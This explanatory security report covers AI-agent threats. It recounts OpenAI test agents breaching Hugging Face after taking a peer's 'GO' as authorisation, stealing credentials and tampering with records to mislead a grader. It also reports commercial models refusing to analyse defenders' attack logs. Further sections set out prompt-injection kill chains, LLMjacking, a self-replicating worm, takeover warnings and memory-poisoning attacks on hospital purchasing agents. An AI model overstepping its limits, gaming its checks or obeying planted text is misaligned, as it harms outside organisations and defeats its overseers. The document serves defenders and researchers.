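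Investigators disagree about the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about how the grader worked. METR's account is better supported than Hugging Face's because METR read the agents' reasoning text, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. One leading agent also pursued the idea that Hugging Face's machines might be hosting the test's target programs, but the agents checked and found no evidence of this. A company can therefore become a target because an agent wrongly supposes it holds something, which is hard to foresee in a threat model.

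The agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, though the sender had no authority to grant it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent joined in. A few refused and called the activity unethical in their reasoning.

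Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Some of these shortcuts had earned the model a reward. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, mostly in small tests, to mislead the automatic grader.

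### What the figures count

| Figure | Who counted | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | METR | Agents on the main message board, 8–13 July | The boards of May and June, and activity after 13 July |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | METR | Items on that board, many reassembled from fragments | Messages the agents exchanged elsewhere |
| About 700 agents | METR | Agents on the board that joined the attack | Agents that METR's data did not capture |
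| About 17,600 actions | Hugging Face | Intruder actions recovered from logs, 9–13 July | Actions that left no recoverable log |

OpenAI's two August publications give no agent counts, so the counts depend on METR's analysis of data that OpenAI supplied. METR tested the data by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July, though the transcripts record only a little over 90 per cent of that activity because many have gaps. The figure of 1,200 agents is therefore a good estimate for that board in that week, but it isn't a total for the whole affair, because OpenAI set the investigation's dates, which excluded earlier and later activity.

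The count of 700 is less certain because it depends on what counts as joining an attack. METR had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR acknowledges that the model made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also can't rule out that the model misled its researchers. An error of a hundred agents either way would not change what the case means for defenders.

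Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later timeline lists about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. The count begins on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it includes preparation as well as the break-in. Dividing the 17,600 actions by METR's figure of 700 agents would give an average that means little, because METR's figure comes from OpenAI's transcripts, whereas Hugging Face's comes mainly from logs recovered from the base on Modal, and many agents helped without acting through that base.

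Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. But Hugging Face says that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

The training company SANS, citing Hugging Face, writes that the intruder took no user data. Hugging Face itself makes a narrower claim, that the only customer content accessed was five datasets connected with the tests and some records of search queries. OpenAI adds that an agent downloaded a large private file from a user's account.

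### Four assumptions that failed

OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, so a diagram of the test would have shown no connections between them. But the package service accepted data from any agent, and each agent could see what the others had fetched. Any store that two agents can both write to and read is a channel between them, whatever its purpose. At the clinic, two agents that both use the courier's tracking service might pass text to each other through it, even if the clinic had never given them shared notes.

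OpenAI had introduced the package service partly to stop agents from contacting public websites directly, but the agents got around this by making the service send requests to the internet for them. The service was a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of agents that had none. A cautious threat model would assume that anyone using a shared service can reach everything the service can, unless a separate control limits it. The July repairs blocked the flaw that OpenAI had found but left the service connected to both the agents and the internet, and the agents found a new flaw.

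Rebuilding the service on 6 July erased every message on the board. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents had a new board that used a different feature of the same service. Removing the first board didn't stop agents from communicating this way, because they still had impossible tasks, a large budget and a service they could all write to. The research model had also gone through training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to use such boards. This case is a reason to add the model itself to the earlier list of places where a compromise can persist. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

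The remaining assumption was that hostile activity comes from outside. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June knew that the suspicious activity came from ExploitGym. OpenAI does not explain their advice, but staff can easily dismiss a hacking alarm that they trace to their own hacking test. Knowing the source was not enough to determine whether the agents had crossed a boundary that the test was meant to respect. The agents crossed one by scanning the internal network, and staff would probably have responded differently to the same activity from a stranger.

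### What each organisation changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model and related models. Although OpenAI had built the models, it did not have a complete list of what was running, and it then found one more version, which it stopped on 29 July. Agents that execute untrusted code must now run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls.

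OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes new rules for people. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have reversed the decision of 27 June if the alarm had counted as severe, because nobody could have shown it to be false. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them.

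OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors by studying this incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test. OpenAI also found that its customers' standing instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. But if 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold cut would still leave about ten, and in July one agent found 14 keys, which were enough to supply the rest.

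Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its data processing, replaced the stolen credentials and, according to SANS, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The break-in had happened largely over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. It also learned to keep a capable model on its own machines, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs. Their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

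JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory. Willison points out that the release notes for the new version credit OpenAI with reporting eight of them. Other companies that ran Artifactory were exposed to the same flaws until they updated, so the fix protects many more organisations than the two in the news.

### A warning, a new kind of attacker or carelessness

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The best evidence for this reading is the number of agents that joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in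 KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that no language model has shown more autonomy in a cyber operation.

Forlini quotes a Hugging Face engineer who found that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests the agents were not trying to cause damage, but they did take credentials and copy private data to places where others could read it.

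In its technical report, OpenAI also describes the agents as a new kind of attacker, the first known group of automated agents to attack without authorisation, and expects criminals to build such groups on purpose. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson on 16 July, before it knew that no criminal was behind the attack. The distinction hardly mattered to its defenders, who faced thousands of attempts, stolen keys and movement from machine to machine, and had to cut the intruder off whatever its motive.

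The comparison is weaker for the agents' goals and persistence. These agents were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI to keep running them. On 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator of the attack, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped. The agents also got in one another's way, and METR found it hard to tell how much their coordination helped. The incident is strong evidence that a group of agents can carry out an intrusion like this, but it is little help in predicting how soon criminals will use agents this way.

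Others see the intrusion as a human failure. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told KTVU that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that blaming a rogue AI shifts some of the blame away from the company. The record supports much of this view. OpenAI gave every agent the same login, connected them all to a service with internet access, left its reasoning monitors off and resumed testing two days after it discovered that agents had taken over the service.

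Cools's claim that the AI followed its instructions is weaker. According to METR, the instructions told each agent to use only the intended weakness. Carelessness also can't explain everything that happened, because the software's makers didn't know about several of the flaws, so installing updates promptly would not have fixed them. Carelessness does explain why OpenAI did not act on two months of warnings. Better isolation might have stopped the agents in May, but it would not have changed how readily they joined in once they could.

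Schneier asks why the US hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main anti-hacking law. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped. A prosecutor would need to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

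### Later disclosures and the regulators

Details of the agents' activity became public over months. OpenAI said in late July that its models had also broken into four accounts on four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company first disclosed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August. Outside researchers then linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public, and that its staff learned of their agents' role in the RubyGems case from an outside group. Organisations that rely on a developer to tell them about such an intrusion may therefore learn of it late.

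OpenAI's was not the only such incident. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

The European Commission asked both companies for details in October, an inquiry that Euronews treats as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI law (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources say the decision could slip to January. The escapes happened during internal tests, and the law exempts some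 research, but the same sources say the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess the risks of that research.

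## How far the malware and botnet comparisons hold

Security writers often describe a hijacked agent as infected with malware, and a group of hijacked agents as a botnet. Both comparisons help defenders notice the stages of an attack and the attacker's continuing orders. But they mislead a defender who expects to find a malicious program or an unfamiliar login, because a hijacked agent may do all its damage with the organisation's own software and valid credentials.

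### The promptware argument

Brodt and colleagues make the fullest case for the malware comparison. They define promptware as prompts, in text, images or sound, that attackers engineer to behave like malware. The model carries out the instructions in place of the operating system. The term excludes ordinary software flaws in AI products, such as memory errors, because an attacker can exploit them without the model.

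Brodt and colleagues think the usual comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection understates the danger. SQL injection typically affects one database, but a malicious prompt can affect everything the application has permission to use. Depending on those permissions, the result may be data theft, spyware, a worm or the attacker's code running on a user's computer.

Their kill chain has seven stages:

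1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions tell it to refuse (jailbreaking).
3. Reconnaissance: the text leads the model to look for files, tools and data within its reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker changes the agent's orders from outside.
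6. Lateral movement: the compromise spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data or making a payment.

Promptware attackers study the target after entry, rather than before it as in Lockheed Martin's older kill chain. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page may not know which agents will read it, but can use the model to identify what each one can do. Many attackers skip this stage because they write the prompt for one known product.

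Privilege escalation is the stage that fits AI agents least well. On an ordinary computer, an intruder who escalates gains rights they did not have, and the system's records may show the change. Jailbreaking changes only which requests the model will carry out. The clinic's agent can already read patients' letters, so it needs no new rights to leak them, and it may not need a jailbreak if the request looks routine. A defender who watches for changes in account rights would not detect the leak.

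### Counting the stages

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 attacks and studies. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 of these crossed four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. Their tables list 22, of which 15 date from 2025 or January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
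| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

No attack crossed more than five stages, and the email worm Morris II had crossed five by March 2024. Most of the growth therefore came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations, but one caused real losses in November 2024, when somebody used tricks such as posing as an administrator to get an agent called Freysa to pay out $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

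The number of stages is also less informative than it seems. Every case includes initial access and a final action, and all but three include a jailbreak, so three stages is close to the minimum. Of the 22 cases with four or more stages, 17 include persistence and the other 5 include lateral movement. The growth in stages therefore largely reflects AI applications gaining memory and connections to other systems. A team can limit both in its own applications, however attackers' methods change.

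Brodt and colleagues group 21 kinds of defence by the stage of an attack they interrupt. One is to have the agent settle its list of steps before it reads any outside text. A malicious email then can't add a payment to a job about delivery dates. But if the job already includes a payment, the email may still change the account number, so the clinic also needs to check the number.

### Four meanings of "AI botnet"

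People use the phrase "AI botnet" for at least four different things, and each calls for a different response.

| Name used here | What it is | Who sets the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-run botnet | Ordinary infected computers, with an AI agent doing the operator's work | A criminal | The Gemini CLI operator, 2026 |
| Stolen model access | Other people's AI models, which an attacker uses to plan attacks | A criminal | The tool that Symantec's decoy captured, 2026 |
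| Hijacked agents | Other people's agents, which follow text that an attacker controls | The attacker | ChatGPT ZombAI, 2024 |
| Self-organised agents | Agents that begin working together without anyone telling them to | Their developer, with additions by the agents | The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |

Earlier sections described hijacked agents and self-organised agents. The other two are closer to conventional crime.

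### An agent that ran a botnet in a dental clinic

A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro controlled eight computers in a dental clinic using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, analyses more than 200 logs of his sessions between 19 March and 21 April 2026. He asked the agent in Russian which computers were online or what files were on a doctor's PC, and it sent the commands to the machines and reported back. He also gained access to the clinic's patient-management database.

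Gemini was working for its user, who had falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester; nobody had hijacked it. The infected computers ran a conventional script that checked a server for commands every five seconds. The clinic's defenders therefore faced ordinary malware that ordinary methods could have found. TrendAI recommends looking for regular calls to an outside server and for scripts that run from unusual folders, because the operator can have the agent change file names and web addresses in moments.

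The six minutes in the title is how long the agent took to set up a new control server after firewalls and antivirus software began blocking the old connections. Getting the botnet working again took much longer. The operator gave the order at 12:42, came back from a break at 14:20 to find no computers connected, and had them all back at 15:22, after he shut down the old server on the agent's advice. A botnet that recovers in under three hours is still a problem for anyone planning a takedown.

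By TrendAI's count, the AI produced 89 per cent of the text in the logs and did all the coding. TrendAI adds that the whole operation fits in three text files of about five kilobytes, which even a non-technical criminal could use. The logs don't show that a beginner could run the operation from those files, because this operator already had a working botnet and the agent wrote its instructions by summarising his existing set-up. A beginner would also have to infect some computers.

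Gemini's safeguards had some effect. When he asked for a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, Gemini refused and he moved on to something else. At other times it refused a request but suggested how he could do the work by hand.

### Stolen access to AI models

The security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model server. In the summer of 2026 an attacker's tool sent the decoy its full working instructions, which were meant for a real model to carry out. The tool is designed to find publicly reachable models and use them to plan break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker has no account for a provider to ban. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

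Symantec observed the request itself, which included descriptions of about 74 tools and text meant to override a model's safeguards. A day later, a second request from another address asked the model to decode a script that would install cryptocurrency-mining software, but the decoy ran neither request.

The rest of the story describes instructions, which told the model to scan the internet for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, install miners and reinfect the same systems, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec has given no count of victims. The decoy's total of more than 127,000 requests can't be used instead, because most of them came from strangers looking for open models or trying stolen keys. The summary of TechRadar's article, Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026), describes the agent as "recruiting other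 agents", which reports an instruction as something that happened and calls a model an agent.

Other decoys give firmer evidence that criminals use stolen models. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three separate operators used the lab's exposed decoy servers to power their tools between March and May 2026. One of them sent instructions to attack a live French auction site, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026).

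Infobae reports that SentinelLabs and the internet-mapping company Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. The servers were spread across 130 countries, and about half could carry out automated actions as well as produce text. Ollama doesn't require a password unless the owner sets one up. Nobody knows how many of these servers attackers have used.

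"Botnet" is a poor fit for these servers. A botnet's machines carry out attacks, but a stolen model is only used for planning, while the attacker's own tools do the scanning and breaking in, as Infosecurity Magazine explains. The attacker doesn't need to install anything on the server, so the owner may only have to add a password. If the server can also run commands, the owner has to check what the attacker did with them.

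### Comparing malware with a hijacked agent

| | Conventional malware or botnet | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | A program | Text, an image or sound that the agent reads |
| Execution | The computer runs the program | The model interprets the text and calls tools |
| Certainty of effect | Usually the same result on the same system | Varies between runs and between models |
| Identity used | The infected user's account or a stolen one | The agent's own valid account |
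| Signs of infection | Unfamiliar files, programs and network traffic | Ordinary calls made for the wrong purpose |
| Spread | Software flaws and weak passwords | Messages, files and notes that other agents read |
| Central point of failure | A control server, sometimes with backups | The page or mailbox that carries orders, or the model's provider |
| Removal | Delete the program and close the flaw, or rebuild the machine | Delete the text from every store, then undo what the agent changed |

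Virus scanners usually miss planted text, and adding a known malicious sentence to their lists would help little because an attacker can keep rewording it.

Attacks on agents are harder to investigate because they may not work every time. A malware analyst can usually see what a suspicious program does by running it on an isolated computer. If a malicious email works on an agent one time in ten, an analyst who replays it ten times will see nothing wrong in 35 per cent of cases ($0.9^{10}$), so clean replays don't prove that the email is harmless.

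The same uncertainty can also help defenders. Brodt and colleagues note that any given jailbreak becomes less effective as providers update their models and filters. Ordinary software often improves more slowly because each owner has to install the update. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* notes that the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 even though a fix had been available for months. The malware comparison is too pessimistic on this point, because a provider that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once, although an update may also bring new weaknesses.

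The comparison misleads most about identity and signs of infection. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, one of the 36 cases, an attacker could plant text through a company's online sales enquiry form. Researchers showed that the attacker could also buy an expired web address for $5, which was still on the list of approved destinations, and receive customer records there. The software treated the form, the agent and the destination as legitimate, so a search for malware or stolen logins would have found nothing.

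Conventional intruders also use stolen passwords and an administrator's own tools, so hijacked agents differ from them in degree. But an intruder with a stolen password may log in from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, while a hijacked agent makes its calls from the same machine, at the same times and with the same account as before. Defenders therefore have to check whether each call fits the task, as the section on unauthorised control explained.

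They can also plant canary tokens, which are unique pieces of false data that set off an alarm if anyone reads or sends them. The clinic could create a letter about a patient who doesn't exist. An agent that opens the letter while looking for a fridge delivery would set off the alarm, even if its login is valid. The alarm is raised only once the agent is already reading private data, so canary tokens limit the damage but don't prevent the attack.

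The malware comparison holds best for the earlier attacks in which injected text leads an agent to run ordinary malware. The botnet comparison is useful for understanding how hijacked agents can keep receiving new orders, but of little use for estimating how many agents an attacker could gather. Mirai, a botnet of cameras and other household devices, infected more than 65,000 machines on its first day in 2016 and later peaked above 600,000, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese news article. Mirai could attack any vulnerable device it could reach over the internet, whereas planted text spreads only between agents that read one another's output, and only if they obey it. The number of contacts and the chance of success therefore limit its spread, as in the earlier model.

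### Takedowns

Police often fight a botnet by seizing the servers that send its orders. The US Department of Justice did this to four botnets in March 2026, in coordination with Germany and Canada. A seizure cuts off the operator but leaves the devices with the same weaknesses. In August 2025 US authorities took control of Rapper Bot, a botnet of hijacked video recorders and routers, and rivals quickly recaptured many of the freed devices.

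Hijacked agents could change hands in a similar way. If the clinic's agent has a memory entry telling it to obey a certain web page, taking down the page stops the orders but leaves the entry in place. Whoever controls that web address next will control the agent. ForcedLeak showed that an expired address can be bought cheaply, so a defender who seizes an address should not let it lapse. The agents' owners still have to delete the entry.

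When an AI agent runs a botnet, seizing the server is still worthwhile but disrupts the botnet for less time. TrendAI advises defenders to combine any seizure with network blocking and to watch for infected machines trying to reconnect. At the dental clinic, cleaning the eight computers would have done more lasting good than seizing either server.

An operator who relies on a commercial model has another weakness, the account with the provider. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of SANS says that a conventional botnet costs little to run once its operator has hijacked the devices, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A provider can see the activity and cut it off, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

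Attackers can avoid this control in two ways. They can steal access to models, so that a ban falls on the victim's account while the attacker moves on to another open server. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No provider can withdraw a copy that an attacker already has or block requests sent to it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that in a number of cases attackers switched to such models after running into Claude's safeguards.

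Lee notes that an attacker who runs an open-weight model still has to pay for the computing. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* tested a way around that cost. The researchers released a worm in an isolated network of 33 machines, where it ran an open-weight model on the computers it captured. Captured machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models, ran the model for copies of the worm on weaker devices. Across 15 runs, the worm gained high-level access to an average of 23 machines and copied itself to an average of 20 over seven days.

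The researchers seeded the network with common weaknesses and left out features that would help the worm hide, so these figures don't predict its success in a real company. They do show that an attack can continue with no account to close and no single server to seize. But copies on small devices depended on the machines with GPUs, so isolating those machines first would have left many copies without instructions.

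### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He starts from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes a group with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

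Such a botnet would combine two of the four meanings, since self-organised agents would be running an ordinary botnet of other people's computers. The argument depends on the agents' abilities growing quickly while their behaviour improves little. The July intrusion is good evidence of misbehaviour, though OpenAI had switched off several safeguards.

Some researchers reject the starting point. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls the Hugging Face case negligence, and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training rewarded. They may be right about the cause, but that doesn't answer Amodei's concern, because a company could be just as careless with a more capable model.

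Other objections are about feasibility. Numa Dhamani of the mobile-security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many separate networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen in practice. But Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said, in effect, that attackers don't need the whole internet, because compromising a few widely used software suppliers would have global effects. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, which supports his point.

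Lee's point about computing power is more serious, because it applies to a botnet of any size. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a related point earlier in the year about a Palisade Research test in which AI models copied themselves to another computer in a deliberately vulnerable network. He says in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be hard to miss.

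Anthropic responded to such objections in October with experiments on much smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of O'Reilly's figure, and transferring it could easily pass for a software update.

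Zhou and Freeman report that small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, can do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they combine them. Only GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's defenders used, and stronger models completed the whole process. The test network was simplified and lacked some security measures, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

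Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*) that he saw an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". The word "entire" in Amodei's warning deserves that criticism. A smaller botnet that agents run and no provider can switch off is more plausible. Agents have broken into a company without being told to, one has run a criminal's botnet, and a laboratory worm has operated without a provider, but no public report describes a case that combines all three.

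Zhou and Freeman expect such a botnet to spread slowly, doubling over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 65 days to grow from one infected device to three million, which would give defenders far more time than Mirai did. To shrink a botnet growing at that rate, defenders would have to clean more than a fifth of the infected devices every day. Many of those would be television boxes and smart ovens, whose owners would have little reason to suspect an infection.

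## A worked threat model for a purchasing network

In a purchasing scenario from the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives one agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

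PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. In most finance offices, different people order goods and pay for them, so a fraudster has to mislead two people. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions for much the same reason. The threat model below follows that advice by dividing the work among four agents at an invented hospital. The agents still share a memory and trust one another, so an attacker has several ways in.

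### The diagram in words

The mail agent receives suppliers' emails and sends each attachment to a conversion service, run by another company, which returns the contents as plain text. The mail agent writes notes about suppliers to the shared memory and passes invoices to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent places orders, keeps the suppliers' records, including their bank details, and approves invoices. The payments agent pays approved invoices through the hospital's bank. Every night the audit agent reads the day's payments and reports anything odd to the finance manager. All four agents run on the same model.

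| Part | Who can put text into it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion service | Suppliers, its operator and anyone who compromises it | The text of every attachment |
| Mail agent | Anyone who knows the hospital's address; the conversion service | Shared memory; messages to the purchasing agent |
| Shared memory | The mail and purchasing agents | What all four agents read |
| Purchasing agent | The mail agent, the shared memory and hospital staff | Orders, supplier records and approvals |
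| Payments agent | The purchasing agent and the shared memory | The hospital's bank balance |
| Audit agent | Payment records and the shared memory | The nightly report |

The conversion service can alter any invoice before an agent reads it. Nobody thought it risky because it can't place an order or make a payment.

### Assets, principals, adversaries and boundaries

The hospital's most obvious asset is its money. It also needs to protect the suppliers' bank details, the rules for approving invoices, the shared memory, the logs and the agents' keys. Its ability to buy supplies is an asset too, because the wards will still need gloves when someone shuts the agents down.

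The principals are the finance manager, who sets limits and approval rules, and the ward staff, who may request goods within their budgets. Suppliers may send invoices but may not give instructions. The threat model should state what each principal has allowed, in words that the principal has checked. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a man whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had set a permission to "Always" but thought the agent would still ask him about offers.

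The adversaries are a fraudster who can send email, someone who controls the conversion service, and an employee who wants a false invoice paid. Schneider advises teams to also treat each agent as a possible adversary and write a one-sentence story for it. For example, a misled purchasing agent approves invoices that look routine, and a fraudster gets paid. He finds that teams tend to overlook the possibility that someone will turn an agent against its own user.

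The network has trust boundaries where email and converted text reach the mail agent, where the mail agent writes to the shared memory, where it hands over to the purchasing agent, and where an approval becomes a bank payment. The boundaries inside the network are the easiest to miss because both sides belong to the hospital.

### A supplier document that leads to a payment

A fraudster emails an invoice in a real supplier's name and says the supplier has changed banks. Alternatively, the fraudster compromises the conversion service and changes the account number on a genuine invoice, so even an invoice sent from the supplier's real address reaches the mail agent with the wrong account number. In both cases, the attack enters through text the mail agent reads. The mail agent reports the new account, the purchasing agent updates the supplier's record and approves the invoice, and the payments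 agent pays it.

The hospital loses control when the purchasing agent edits the record, because an outsider has then decided where the supplier's money goes. The edit also makes the compromise persist, because deleting the email would leave the false account number in the record. The hospital would then pay the real supplier's later invoices to the fraudster until the supplier complained.

The earliest control that breaks this path is a fixed form for the handover between the mail agent and the purchasing agent. The form has fields for the order number, invoice number and amount, but none for a bank account, so it works even if nobody recognises the fraud. Second, only finance staff should be able to change bank details, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a similar invoice attack and also suggests that a person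 confirm bank accounts. It accepts that staff can't check every detail of every invoice, but changes to bank details are rare enough to check.

The history of the supplier's record would reveal the attack, provided it shows each change, the document it was based on and who asked for it. A new account number with no request from finance staff would stand out. The payment log would show only an approved invoice from a known supplier.

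Digital signatures on the payment would not help. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) showed this for the Agent Payments Protocol, where signatures prove that someone authorised a purchase and that nobody altered it, but put no limit on the decision behind it. In tests, text from a seller led shopping agents to fetch another user's payment details or to fill a cart that didn't match the listing. Software that tied each lookup to the session that requested it and compared the cart with the listing blocked both attacks, with no false alarms.

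A third attack contained nothing the software could detect. A single factual claim, such as a statement about stock, led the agent to choose a more expensive product in 73.3 per cent of tests on a Google model. The hospital's form has the same weakness. If a supplier writes that the gloves on order are discontinued and offers a more expensive pair, and the purchasing agent agrees to the change, the new order and the invoice will match. The hospital can have a person approve any price above the one in the original request.

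### A planted memory that changes later approvals

A new supplier says in its welcome pack that the hospital has agreed to pay its invoices without checking them against delivery notes. The mail agent saves this to the shared memory as a fact about the supplier. Weeks later, the supplier sends an invoice for goods that never arrived. The purchasing agent finds the memory entry, treats it as hospital policy and approves the payment.

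The attack enters through the mailbox and persists in the shared memory, so deleting the welcome pack would not remove it. The hospital loses control only when the purchasing agent applies the false rule, which could be long after everyone has forgotten the pack. The harm is a series of payments for nothing, each small enough to look normal.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of delayed effect. The researchers exposed an agent to a malicious instruction, removed it, and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. In one case, the agent wrote a routine expense summary but named the wrong company as the payee. Across four combinations of agent and model, the agents followed a saved instruction in 59 to 76 per cent of the later tasks. In about 56 per cent, they also completed the task with no visible anomaly, such as looping or contradicting themselves.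 The researchers made the instruction easier to plant by asking the agent to adopt a working convention, so these rates apply only once a false rule is in memory.

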